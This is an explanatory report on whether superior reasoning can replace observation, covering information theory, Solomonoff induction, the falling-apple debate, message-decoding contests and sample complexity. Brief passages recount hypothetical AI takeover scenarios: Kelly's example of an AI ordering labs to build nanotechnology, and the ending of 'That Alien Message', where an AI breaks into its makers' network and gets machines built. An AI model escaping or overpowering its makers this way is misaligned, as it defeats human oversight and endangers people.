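# Whether intelligence can substitute for data and observation

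## The question and the terms it needs

To ask whether intelligence can substitute for data is to ask how much a reasoner can find out by thinking harder about the observations it already has, instead of making new ones. Philosophers have argued over a version of this question for centuries. Rationalists held that reason alone can yield knowledge of the world, while empiricists held that such knowledge has to come from experience. Since the 2000s the question has also divided people who write about artificial intelligence. Many of them expect machines that think much better than humans, but they disagree about how soon such a machine could cure a disease, build a new technology or overpower its makers. Much of that disagreement is about how many experiments the machine would have to run first.

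In this report, "observation" and "data" both mean any record that came from contact with the world. The definition is deliberately broad, and covers both a thermometer reading and a laboratory notebook from 1920 that a language model was trained on. A machine that has never run an experiment may therefore hold a huge number of observations.

The argument often mixes three kinds of question. Some need no observation, such as whether a given number is prime. Some have answers that could be worked out from existing records but haven't been. For others, such as how many coins are in a stranger's pocket, no available record contains the answer.

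### Two views

In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people, even Einstein, draw only a tiny part of what they could from their observations. The essay describes an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a binary pattern, one bit a second, and from a few such transmissions, ten years apart, scientists work out much of the physics of the universe that sent them. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He accepts that finite data support only so much inference, but objects that people who hear of a limit assume it is close to what humans manage.

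Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, took the other side a few months later in *Thinkism* (2008). He criticizes a scenario in which a new AI solves protein design within hours, emails orders to a few laboratories and has working nanotechnology by the end of the week. He calls the belief behind it "thinkism", the idea that solving problems only requires thinking about them smartly enough. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading the whole scientific literature and contemplating it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. As he puts it, "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." He grants that AI will speed up science and pose questions no human would.

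Kelly's essay makes two separate claims, that the existing literature lacks the facts and that experiments on living things take calendar time, however fast the experimenter thinks. The claim about time is easy to defend for a mouse that lives two years. The claim about the literature concerns what millions of papers jointly contain, and Kelly offers no way to measure that.

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, restates the dispute as a more workable question: given certain sensory data, how difficult is it for a certain agent to come to a certain conclusion? It points to inventions whose ingredients were available for centuries before anyone combined them. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. This is a fair point about human slowness, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, since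 someone in antiquity would still have had to build the balloon to find out whether it flew. *Think Twice* also concedes that science needs experiments. It suggests that a better mind might choose them better and learn as much from ten as a lesser mind does from a thousand, though the figures are only illustrative.

Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, defends a version of Kelly's position in medicine. The essay responds to people in the AI industry who expect machine intelligence to cure disease largely on its own. Clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug, and Teslo calls the human data they produce "ultimately irreplaceable". If that is right, existing records don't contain a drug's effect in patients, and we can learn it only by giving patients the drug.

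Much of the essay, however, concerns obstacles other than missing data. The scientists who saved an infant known as "baby KJ" with a custom gene-editing therapy have the science they need but cannot easily repeat the treatment for the next child because manufacturing costs too much, partly due to regulation. Teslo also cites Eroom's law, the decades-long fall in new drugs approved per dollar of research even as scientific tools improved. The trend shows that better tools have not been enough, but not how much of the problem is missing data and how much is cost, rules or political will. Only the missing data bears on whether thought can replace observation.

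### Counting what is missing

These writers all think reasoning is useful but limited. They disagree about how much it can do. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives a way to express this in numbers.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to the possible answers before seeing some new piece of evidence. A *bit* is the information in one answer that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. *Entropy* is the average number of bits a reasoner still lacks. If each possible answer x has probability p(x), the entropy is

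H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

To a burglar who knows nothing about a lock with 1,024 combinations, each combination has probability 1/1,024. The entropy is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Ten yes-or-no answers would identify the right combination if each one halved the remaining candidates.

Suppose the burglar now finds old records of the codes the owner has used on other locks, and they show that the owner favours family birthdays. The burglar therefore assigns half the probability to 16 combinations and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 1,008. Each of the 16 favoured combinations has probability 1/32, and together they contribute 16 × (1/32) × 5 = 2.5 bits. Each of the others has probability 1/2,016, and together they contribute about 5.5 bits. The total is very nearly 8 bits, so the records have reduced the burglar's uncertainty by about 2 bits.

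Saving only two bits raises the chance that a burglar with time for 16 tries will open the lock from under 2 percent to 50 percent. The saving came from earlier observation, because somebody had watched the owner or kept the list. The burglar had to think to notice the birthdays, but that information was already in the list. A far cleverer burglar without the list would still be 10 bits short.

*Mutual information* puts a number on that relation. It is the average amount by which learning one quantity, Y, reduces the entropy of another, X:

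I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once Y is known. If every list the burglar might have found would have been equally revealing, the mutual information between list and combination is about 2 bits. A theorem called the data processing inequality then says that no calculation performed on the list alone can raise that figure. Kelly's point has solid mathematics behind it, in other words, wherever the records really are that thin. Yudkowsky's essay states a matching rule, that one more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. "Expected" matters there. A lucky first try at the dial eliminates 1,023 combinations at a stroke, but luck like that comes once in 1,024 attempts, and the average yield of a first try by the burglar without records is about a hundredth of a bit.

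The theorem does not specify how much information a given record holds, and intuition is a poor guide to that. *Think Twice* describes a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a 6-by-7-pixel portrait of about 168 bits, and takes this as a sign that a good mind needs surprisingly little information. But 168 bits is plenty, since perhaps 120 billion people have ever lived and picking out one of them takes about 37 bits. The respondents had also been seeing Napoleon's picture all their lives. An equally intelligent viewer who had never seen it could not have got the name from those pixels, however hard they tried. When a clever agent seems to need less data than others, it is worth checking how much of the difference was already in its prior.

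Rival hypotheses sometimes fit all the available evidence, a situation philosophers call *underdetermination*. In Yudkowsky's own story, two theories about the first transmission survive years of work by the best minds on Earth. One treats the picture as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as the state of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. Further thought does not settle the choice between them, but the first 128 bits of the second transmission do.

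To someone working on it, an underdetermined problem can look just like one that is merely too hard, but the two have different remedies. In *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures*, Wu and Xu (2018) separate them with two thresholds. Below the information-theoretic threshold, the data are too noisy for anyone to recover the answer, however much computation they use. Above the computational threshold, a program can recover it in reasonable time. Between the two, the data contain the answer, but as far as researchers can tell, extracting it takes an impractical amount of computation.

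A standard example is the planted clique. Among a million people, a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone then secretly picks a group and makes all its members acquainted. An investigator receives the complete list of who knows whom and has to find the group. If it has fewer than about 40 members (twice the base-2 logarithm of a million), the task is hopeless, because chance alone produces groups of mutual acquaintances nearly that large. If it has somewhat more, checking every possible group would find it, but would take far longer than the age of the universe. The standard fast methods start to work only when the group has on the order of a thousand members.

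An information-theoretic limit of this kind is a theorem and will not change. Computational limits are less certain. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey of such problems, notes that a fast method for the middle region may not exist or may not have been found yet. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) likewise refers to the lack of any *known* efficient algorithm. A more intelligent mind could find one. So the room that Yudkowsky sees for a superior mind is the gap between what the data contain and what people have extracted from them, and the size of that gap varies from problem to problem.

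### Where no observation is needed

The gap is as wide as it can be in mathematics and in games with known rules. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power would need no further information. The difference between a beginner and a champion is entirely one of computation.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules, without any human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its neural network began with random settings. For any position, the network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, which a search procedure used to play out possible continuations and choose a move. The rules gave each finished game a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network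 to bring its estimates closer to the actual scores and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and the improved network played the next games. After four hours of training, the program was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. AlphaZero generated all its own training data, about 44 million games over the full run according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025).

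The knowledge a network gains from chess self-play seems paradoxical, because the rules of chess fit on a page and a deterministic calculation adds no information in Shannon's sense. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the problem to the classical theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would gain nothing from self-play, but one with limited computing power gains a lot, because the calculation turns consequences the observer could not see into patterns it can use. However, according to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), a language model that trains on its own output improves only while that output is neither too simple nor too hard for it to learn from.

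AI mathematics in 2026 has gone much further than games. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean tests whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several independent checkers had accepted every step.

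A few months before, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though the attempt produced a new result. The progress since then did not come from measuring anything in nature, though human knowledge did help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays press accounts that experts guided the work for months and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. This knowledge saved work, but in principle a reasoner could have started from the axioms alone, because they already settled the matter. Expert guidance is not always necessary, either. Most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

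*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the prospects of superintelligence, argues that it is a mistake to extrapolate from these successes to chemistry or medicine. Self-play gave the Go program AlphaGo Zero practically unlimited data, and simulated games can stand in for real ones only because games are "simulations by human design". These successes depend on the system having the complete rules and a way to score results that is exact, instant and free. A biologist with a hypothesis about ageing has neither. The skill can also be narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess with AlphaZero's method cannot play Go well.

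Yet the distinction between mathematics and nature is not enough to prove Kelly right, because reasoning can also answer some questions about nature. When scientists already know the governing laws and the starting conditions, they can work out what follows. The difficulty is knowing that the laws and conditions are right. The Navier–Stokes equations, for example, describe the flow of fluids. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports two AI-assisted solutions since September to the famous mathematical problem about them. Those solutions establish what the equations imply, but observation is needed to tell how closely water in a pipe follows them.

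The same goes for a game. Suppose a programmer mistypes one rule of chess, so that knights move a square too far. Self-play would still run smoothly and produce a program that plays the wrong game very well. Even millions of practice games would not reveal the mistake, because they would all follow the faulty rule. It would come to light only when the program played an opponent who used the correct rules.

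## Whether physics could be deduced from a few frames of video

The scientists in *That Alien Message* see a few grids of data and try to infer the rules behind them, whereas a chess program starts with the rules and works out good moves. The first transmission from the stars is a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each, about 4.2 million bits in all, and takes seven weeks to arrive. Neighbouring cells are alike, but more so in one direction than the other, which would be odd for an ordinary flat picture. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show fresh students only the first 32 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224. The second grid reveals motion. The third reveals acceleration and forces a major change to the equations. From the fifth onwards, the grids look almost exactly as expected.

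At the end, the humans turn out to stand for an AI and the aliens for its makers. The aliens think very slowly. The humans break into the aliens' computer network and get machines built in the aliens' world within three alien days of the aliens first speaking to them.

Yudkowsky's moral to this story is a claim about a Bayesian superintelligence, one that updates its probabilities exactly as probability theory prescribes, watching a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he says, general relativity (Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time) would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the dominant one, compared with Newtonian mechanics. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

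*That Alien Message* supports the claim less than it seems to. A reader objected in the comments that the scientists in the story bring to the grids a lifetime of experience in a rich world. Yudkowsky had already argued in the essay that mathematicians would have invented vector spaces and projections even if they had never seen a three-dimensional world. That may be true, but the scientists also know from observation which kinds of mathematics have described a world before.

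### The ideal reasoner behind the claim

Yudkowsky measures his scientists against *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so that simple hypotheses start with an advantage. The probability of seeing a string of data x is then

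P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. As data arrive, programs that would have produced something else drop out, and those that remain predict the next bit in proportion to their weights.

The method's total excess error is limited, however long the data run. Suppose the true source of the data is a program of K bits, which may be probabilistic. Its starting weight is about 2^(−K), so the mixture of all programs gives the actual data at least about 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives them. In logarithmic terms, the mixture loses at most about K bits in total compared with a predictor that used the true program from the start. In the usual form of the theorem, the expected squared errors in the probability of the next bit add up to no more than K × (ln 2)/2. For a source that fits in a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, that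 limit is about 2,800, even if the data never end.

This is a guarantee about prediction. If two theories of gravity imply the same pixels, a reasoner can predict the pixels perfectly without knowing which theory is true. The K in the bound covers more than the laws of physics, because a program that produces the video also needs some description of the camera, the light and the apple.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Computing the sum requires knowing which programs eventually print the data, but some programs keep running without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether such a program will ever finish. A computer can raise its estimate by running more programs for longer, but there is no way to tell how far the estimate still is from the true value. A version with a time limit avoids that problem, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of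 up to 1,000 bits, which is too many to run.

Yudkowsky knows all this and uses the ideal only to mark the outer limit. Besides the halving rule described earlier, he grants that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity if the two have zero correlation across all the worlds the reasoner considers probable. (Strictly, they must have zero mutual information, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.) He would even bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to the limit. The dispute is therefore about what information a few frames of an apple contain.

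### What the frames contain

The claim holds only if the frames contain plenty of information, including some about gravity. The correct law must also be simple enough to stand out among the laws that fit the frames, and the frames must come from a world that obeys it. In 2023 titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, attacked the claim on all these points.

The reply by titotal interprets the claim more strongly than Yudkowsky's wording requires. On this reading, the superintelligence would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent probability after one frame of the apple and one of the grass. titotal justifies this reading by arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the reasoner knows enough to use them.

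Even one frame of video contains a lot of raw information. A webcam frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, has 22 million bits, five times as many as the first grid in the story. titotal agrees that the earliest frames would rule out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patches near its centre shift more than patches near its edge, and a reasoner could infer that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. After that, extra data quickly becomes less useful. The 2,001st frame of a fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000, and a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly more useful information than a toy camera. Yudkowsky makes the same point about repetitive messages, so nobody disputes the principle.

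Three frames of video are enough to show a falling apple accelerate. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame drops about 0.5 cm before the second and another 1.6 cm before the third. The difference of 1.1 cm is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s², multiplied by the square of the time between frames. If the picture covers a metre in 1,000 rows of pixels, this difference is 11 pixels, which any webcam can register.

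Three positions yield only one value for the acceleration, and checking that the value stays constant takes a fourth frame. A reasoner that knew neither the size of an apple nor the time between frames could express the acceleration only in pixels per frame squared.

General relativity changes the prediction very little. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton are of the order of GM/(rc²), or about 0.7 parts in a billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over 1.1 cm, that amounts to about 8 trillionths of a metre, less than a tenth of the width of an atom. Even a perfect camera would not settle which theory is right, because a reasoner that did not already know the Earth's mass could attribute a slightly stronger pull to a slightly heavier planet.

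It is also hard to see from the video that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel and do not visibly approach each other. titotal calculates the attraction between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, but makes an error. The force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which gives each apple an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², about ten times the figure in the post. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet in a little over a day, not the five days stated. Even with this correction, the attraction is far too small to see in the video. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, nearly a million times less than the width of a pixel, and a gentle breeze would push on it billions of times harder than the attraction does. Henry Cavendish needed balls of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such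 an attraction in the 1790s.

### Inventing, ranking and confirming a theory

Many laws would produce the same three frames. titotal suggests that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up downwards unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away. Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that no sensible reasoner would assume the world ends at the edge of the picture, and that anyone who had thought of attraction between masses would soon think of planets. This makes the unseen planet a reasonable hypothesis, but the frames are no better evidence for it than for the spaceship.

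The defenders also argued that a force falling with the square of the distance is the natural choice in three dimensions, because an influence spreading out from a point is spread over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. This too is a reason to consider the law, but the video cannot test it, because over a metre of fall an inverse-square pull from the Earth's centre grows by 3 parts in 10 million and an inverse-cube pull by about 5. A film of planets in orbit would be far more useful, since their distances change a lot.

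Much of the quarrel comes from running together three achievements: inventing a theory, ranking it above its rivals, and confirming it.

A reasoner could invent general relativity without seeing an apple fall. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry decades before Einstein needed it, and a reasoner listing mathematical theories in order of length would eventually reach Einstein's equations without any video. If "under direct consideration" means only that the theory would appear on such a list, the claim is true, but it doesn't depend on the third frame.

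Ranking follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the frames = odds before × P(frames | general relativity) / P(frames | Newton).

General relativity and Newtonian gravity predict the same pixels, so the likelihood ratio is practically 1 and the video leaves the odds between them practically unchanged. Any support for general relativity over Newtonian gravity must come from the prior.

The defenders accept this and argue about the prior. They say that Einstein's field equation is one short line to a mind fluent in curved geometry, and that Newton's law may look simpler only because people take flat space for granted. They add that simplicity should refer to the law itself, not the effort of simulating it. Critics reply that Newton's law takes fewer symbols, and a constant downward acceleration fewer still. Einstein had a strong reason to prefer his theory because he was trying to reconcile gravity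 with experimental results about light and electricity, which a reasoner with three frames lacks. Solomonoff induction does not settle the argument, because the length of a program depends partly on the programming language. No one has shown how long a description of the camera and the scene would need to be, either. One defender guessed that the laws would fit in a kilobyte. A critic objected that the part linking the laws to the pixels would be far longer, so the reasoner might adopt the wrong laws because they made that part shorter. The defender replied that about a megabyte might be enough for that part.

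Some readers thought the apple's colour was more promising than its fall. A commenter under *That Alien Message* proposed that a video of a falling rock would reveal the spectrum of the light and therefore the chemistry of its source. A reasoner might deduce quantum theory from the spectrum, or the laws of electromagnetism and then relativity. Another commenter pointed out that a webcam reduces the spectrum to three numbers per pixel. Very different spectra can give the same three numbers, and no amount of thought can then tell them apart. A camera that recorded full spectra would make this route much more plausible.

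The images might also not show a real world. titotal asks readers to study a picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, whose code includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Defenders answered that someone must have made the pictures, and that a world able to produce programmers probably has rich physics. They are right that an image's existence is evidence about its maker, but no one knows how much could be inferred from it about gravity in particular.

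Confirming general relativity over Newton's theory requires observations for which the two predict measurably different results. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and titotal gives the figure as 38). Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. A webcam pointed at an apple records neither effect, so even a more intelligent observer could not confirm general relativity from its video.

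One defender dropped the claim about three frames and kept only Yudkowsky's broader, more easily tested claim that a strong mind could extract much more from data than people do.

### Messages that people have decoded

*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes the closest real counterpart to the story. In April 2016 the astrophysicist René Heller posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook as a pretend message from a star 50 light years away. The number of digits is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, and the digits form seven black-and-white pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first page marks out the frame, the next two contain numbers in counting order and a list of primes, and the rest contain pictures, each with two large numbers above it.

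Those numbers give sizes and times in the senders' own units. The first number on page four is the wavelength of the transmission. Participants knew from the radio frequency that the wavelength was 66.3 cm, and dividing that by the number on the page gave them the senders' unit of length. With that unit, the number above the picture of an alien came out at 2.45 metres. The pixels would not have given a height in metres without a quantity measured outside the message, which the reasoner with the webcam lacks.

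Heller received 305 replies by early June, including failed attempts, requests for hints and insults. Of these, 66 were correct solutions, submitted by 71 people, including two high-school students. About half the solvers had used public discussions or spoilers. Heller also helped by telling everyone that the pulses were binary digits carrying a message, asking six specific questions about the senders, and revealing, on request, the prime factors and that the message was an image. People also found meaningless patterns, such as the coincidence that 359 is the largest prime below 360, the number of degrees in a circle. Heller argues that most people with internet access had an education very different from his own, but acknowledges that global communication links all human cultures, which makes a truly blind test impossible. He adds that a real message might have several equally plausible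 readings.

A later project gave its decoders less help. In 2023 the artist Daniela de Paulis and a small group of scientists composed a message that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Earth from a spacecraft at Mars. Volunteers extracted the signal from the radio data in ten days but took about a year to decode it. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a father and daughter in the United States decoded it after running simulations for days, and found a moving pattern that suggests cells and amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The makers intended the meaning to be open to interpretation, like that of a work of art, and it is still unsettled.

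Both messages came from people who wanted others to understand them. In June 2022 a member of the online forum LessWrong, inspired by Yudkowsky's story, set a more abstract test, which was to find the process behind an unexplained binary file. The file held 2,095 numbers. A short program had produced them by taking two earlier numbers x and y, appending xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the list, and halving any number that grew too large. The setter allowed two weeks, but participants took only two days to write a program that reproduced the file exactly.

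The setter took this as evidence of the power of intelligence, but also thought the puzzle was too easy, because the numbers were in a standard computer format that participants recognised and the file contained every step of the calculation. The sequel, *Challenge*, removed those advantages. Its program is about as short as the earlier one and uses only basic operations on whole numbers, but takes nearly ten minutes to run. The setter expected to be "shocked" if anyone solved it, and the discussion beneath it contained no solution as of May 2024. A short program accounts for every bit of the file, so the obstacle is computation rather than a lack of data, and a much more capable mind might well get past it.

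Another contest on the forum is more directly relevant to the apple. One participant had predicted that the best way to compress data from a scene would be to model the objects and light in it, and a sceptic responded with a file presented as the output of an alien camera. A solver soon worked out the format, the arrangement of the colour sensors and how the sceptic had added artificial noise. The picture showed a crystal of bismuth. Yet the solver's best compression used a general-purpose program and contained no model of the crystal, because for a single image such a model would have taken more bits than it saved. An ideal reasoner might do better, but the result suggests that the shortest description of one picture need not involve physics.

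### Programs that find laws in video

*Symbolic Pregression* (2020) describes a program that automates a modest version of what Yudkowsky's scientists do. The program takes video of a moving object, even when the image is distorted, and compresses each frame into a few numbers, chosen so that the law connecting them is as simple as possible. In one example it recovers the law of a quartic oscillator, a kind of spring whose stored energy grows with the fourth power of the stretch. The program receives no equation, but the researchers choose footage of a single type of motion and build in the preference for simple laws.

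*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that estimates how many variables are needed to describe a system's state, a step that comes before finding the laws that govern it. The program works from video of systems ranging from elastic double pendulums to flames, without being given any physics. It outputs the number of variables and some candidate variables, but not the equations that relate them.

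*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) applies its method to a spring, a single pendulum, real footage of a double pendulum, and fluid flowing past a cylinder. The double pendulum is a hard case because its motion can be chaotic and friction makes the textbook equations only approximate. For the fluid, the method represented the velocities at every point of the flow with three variables.

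In 2026 Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel2Phys*, went further and had AI agents write down the equations. One agent extracts quantities from the video, such as the position of a moving object. Another measures how fast those quantities change and looks for a short formula that gives the same rates, built from a list of candidate terms such as z, z² and sin(z). It picks the weights of the terms by minimising

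(error in the rates of change)² + λ × (sum of the absolute weights),

where a larger λ pushes more weights to zero and so shortens the formula. A third agent runs the formula forward and compares the result with later frames that the search has not used, much as Yudkowsky's scientists test theories on unseen rows. A fourth decides what to improve next. Li and colleagues report that the method extrapolated 45 percent more accurately than earlier ones.

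This system's agents are language models that can also interpret images and have already learned from large amounts of human writing and pictures. The system also starts with a tool for picking out objects, formulas for spatial derivatives and the list of candidate terms. Li and colleagues warn that a model asked directly for an equation mostly retrieves and recombines what it learned in training. The search also needs more measurements than it has candidate terms, and three frames of a falling apple supply only one measurement of acceleration. With longer footage, the system would probably find that the acceleration is constant, but it could not produce general relativity from a list that contains no curved space.

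*Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (July 2026) describes a program that models systems driven by an outside force, including a vibrating structure filmed in grayscale. The program finds its own variables in the pixels and an equation for how they respond. But it is also given a record of the force applied at every moment of each video. For the apple, that record would describe the pull of the Earth, which is outside the picture.

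## How many observations learning needs, and how far computation lowers the number

Three frames of a falling apple are too few even to check that the pull is constant. In learning theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with inference from examples, the *sample complexity* of a problem is the number of observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. For simple problems, anyone can work out this number on paper, and some of the answers hold for every possible learner.

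### Telling two coins apart

Suppose a casino inspector has to decide whether a coin is fair or lands heads 51 percent of the time. The inspector flips it a number of times fixed in advance and accepts a 5 percent chance of error either way. The best rule is to count the heads and call the coin biased if they exceed about 50.5 percent. Over n flips, chance makes the share of heads vary around its true value with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. To keep errors down to 5 percent, the half-point between 50 and 50.5 has to equal 1.645 standard deviations:

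0.005 = 1.645 × 0.5/√n,

which gives n ≈ 27,000.

A more intelligent inspector would need just as many flips. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best test between two such hypotheses compares how probable each makes the data. No other test with the same rate of false alarms misses less often. For a coin, that comparison depends only on the number of heads, so a superintelligence with the same record of flips could do no better than a test that counts heads. If both kinds of coin are equally likely beforehand, a single flip gives about 0.00007 bits of information about which kind the coin is.

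The number of flips needed falls steeply as the difference grows. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time takes only about 270. For the 51 percent coin, an inspector who may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs about 13,000 flips on average, and one who may examine the coin on a balance might need none. Both reductions come from choosing what to observe, not from thinking harder about a given set of flips.

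### Choosing among many hypotheses

Most problems have more than two candidate answers. Imagine a program with a list of a million rules for telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, one of which is always right. The program receives labelled mushrooms drawn at random from a forest and picks any rule that fits them all. How many mushrooms does it need for a 99 percent chance that its rule errs on at most 1 percent of the forest's mushrooms?

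Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of mushrooms. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the list H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). Keeping that chance below δ requires

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million rules and both ε and δ at 0.01, the answer is about 1,850 mushrooms. This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", after work by Leslie Valiant in 1984. Unlike the figure for the coin, 1,850 is always enough, and an easy problem may need far fewer.

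The number of mushrooms needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a list a million times as long would raise it to only about 3,200. Noise raises it much more. If no rule is perfect and the program has to estimate every rule's error rate to within one percentage point, the standard bound is (1/(2ε²))(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)), or about 96,000 mushrooms for the original list. The ε² in this bound is also why it takes so many flips to detect a slightly biased coin.

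Prior knowledge reduces the number of examples the formula requires. Halving the list of rules saves (ln 2)/ε examples, so at 1 percent error each bit of prior knowledge replaces about 69 mushrooms. A botanist who could rule out all but a thousand of the rules would need about 1,150 mushrooms instead of 1,850. But if the botanist has struck the correct rule off the list, the guarantee no longer holds, and examining more mushrooms will not put the rule back on the list.

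A reasoner can also give each rule h a prior probability p(h), without ruling any out, and replace ln|H| with ln(1/p(h)). It then needs fewer examples to learn a rule it already considered likely. With the prior probabilities used in Solomonoff induction, it would need about 555,000 examples to learn, to the same accuracy, a rule that takes 8,000 bits to write down.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

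David Wolpert proved in 1996 that even a very intelligent mind cannot learn from data without a prior. This result is now called the *no-free-lunch theorem*.

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every mushroom, which makes 1,024 kinds, and a learner has seen the correct label, poisonous or edible, for 1,000 of them. The other 24 kinds can be labeled in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) ways, all of which fit the data. If these are all equally likely, any guess about an unseen kind has a 50% chance of being right, regardless of the learner's method or computing power.

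The theorem averages over every possible labelling, and nearly all of those are patternless. Real mushrooms tend to resemble their relatives, so the theorem does not mean that learning is hopeless, as people sometimes think. But the learner must either get the idea that resemblance matters from earlier observation, including whatever evolution has built into a brain, or assume it. Solomonoff's preference for short programs is an assumption of this kind, which is why the disagreement over general relativity and the apple came down to the prior.

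### The hidden group

None of these bounds includes the computation needed to find the right rule. A laptop can check a million rules against 1,850 mushrooms in seconds, since that takes about two billion comparisons. But no computer could check all 2^8,000 possible rules of 8,000 bits. When an exhaustive search would succeed but no known fast method does, statisticians call this a *statistical-computational gap*.

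The planted clique, the secret group of mutual acquaintances in a network of a million people, shows where both ends of such a gap come from. Chance sets the lower end, because groups of mutual acquaintances also arise by accident. The expected number of accidental groups of k people is the number of ways to choose k people, multiplied by 2^(−k(k−1)/2), the probability that the coin tosses make every pair among them acquainted. In a network of a million, about 130 accidental groups of 33 people are expected, but the chance of even one group of 34 is only about one in 2,000. The threshold of 40 given earlier is slightly higher than necessary here, because the formula behind it is accurate only for far larger networks. A group of 40 would certainly stand out to anyone who could inspect all 10¹⁹² sets of 40 people.

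Fast methods use signs of the group that take less computation to find. The simplest is the number of people each member knows. An ordinary member of the network knows about 500,000 others, give or take 500, and belonging to a hidden group of k people adds about k/2 acquaintances. For a group of 1,000, that addition is no larger than the ordinary variation, so counting acquaintances finds the members reliably only when there are several thousand of them. Better methods combine weak signs from the whole network. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reports that a method from 2015, which passes messages between neighbours, recovers groups down to 0.61√n in a time nearly proportional to the size of the network. In a network of a million people, that is a group of about 600, compared with the usual figure of √n, or 1,000.

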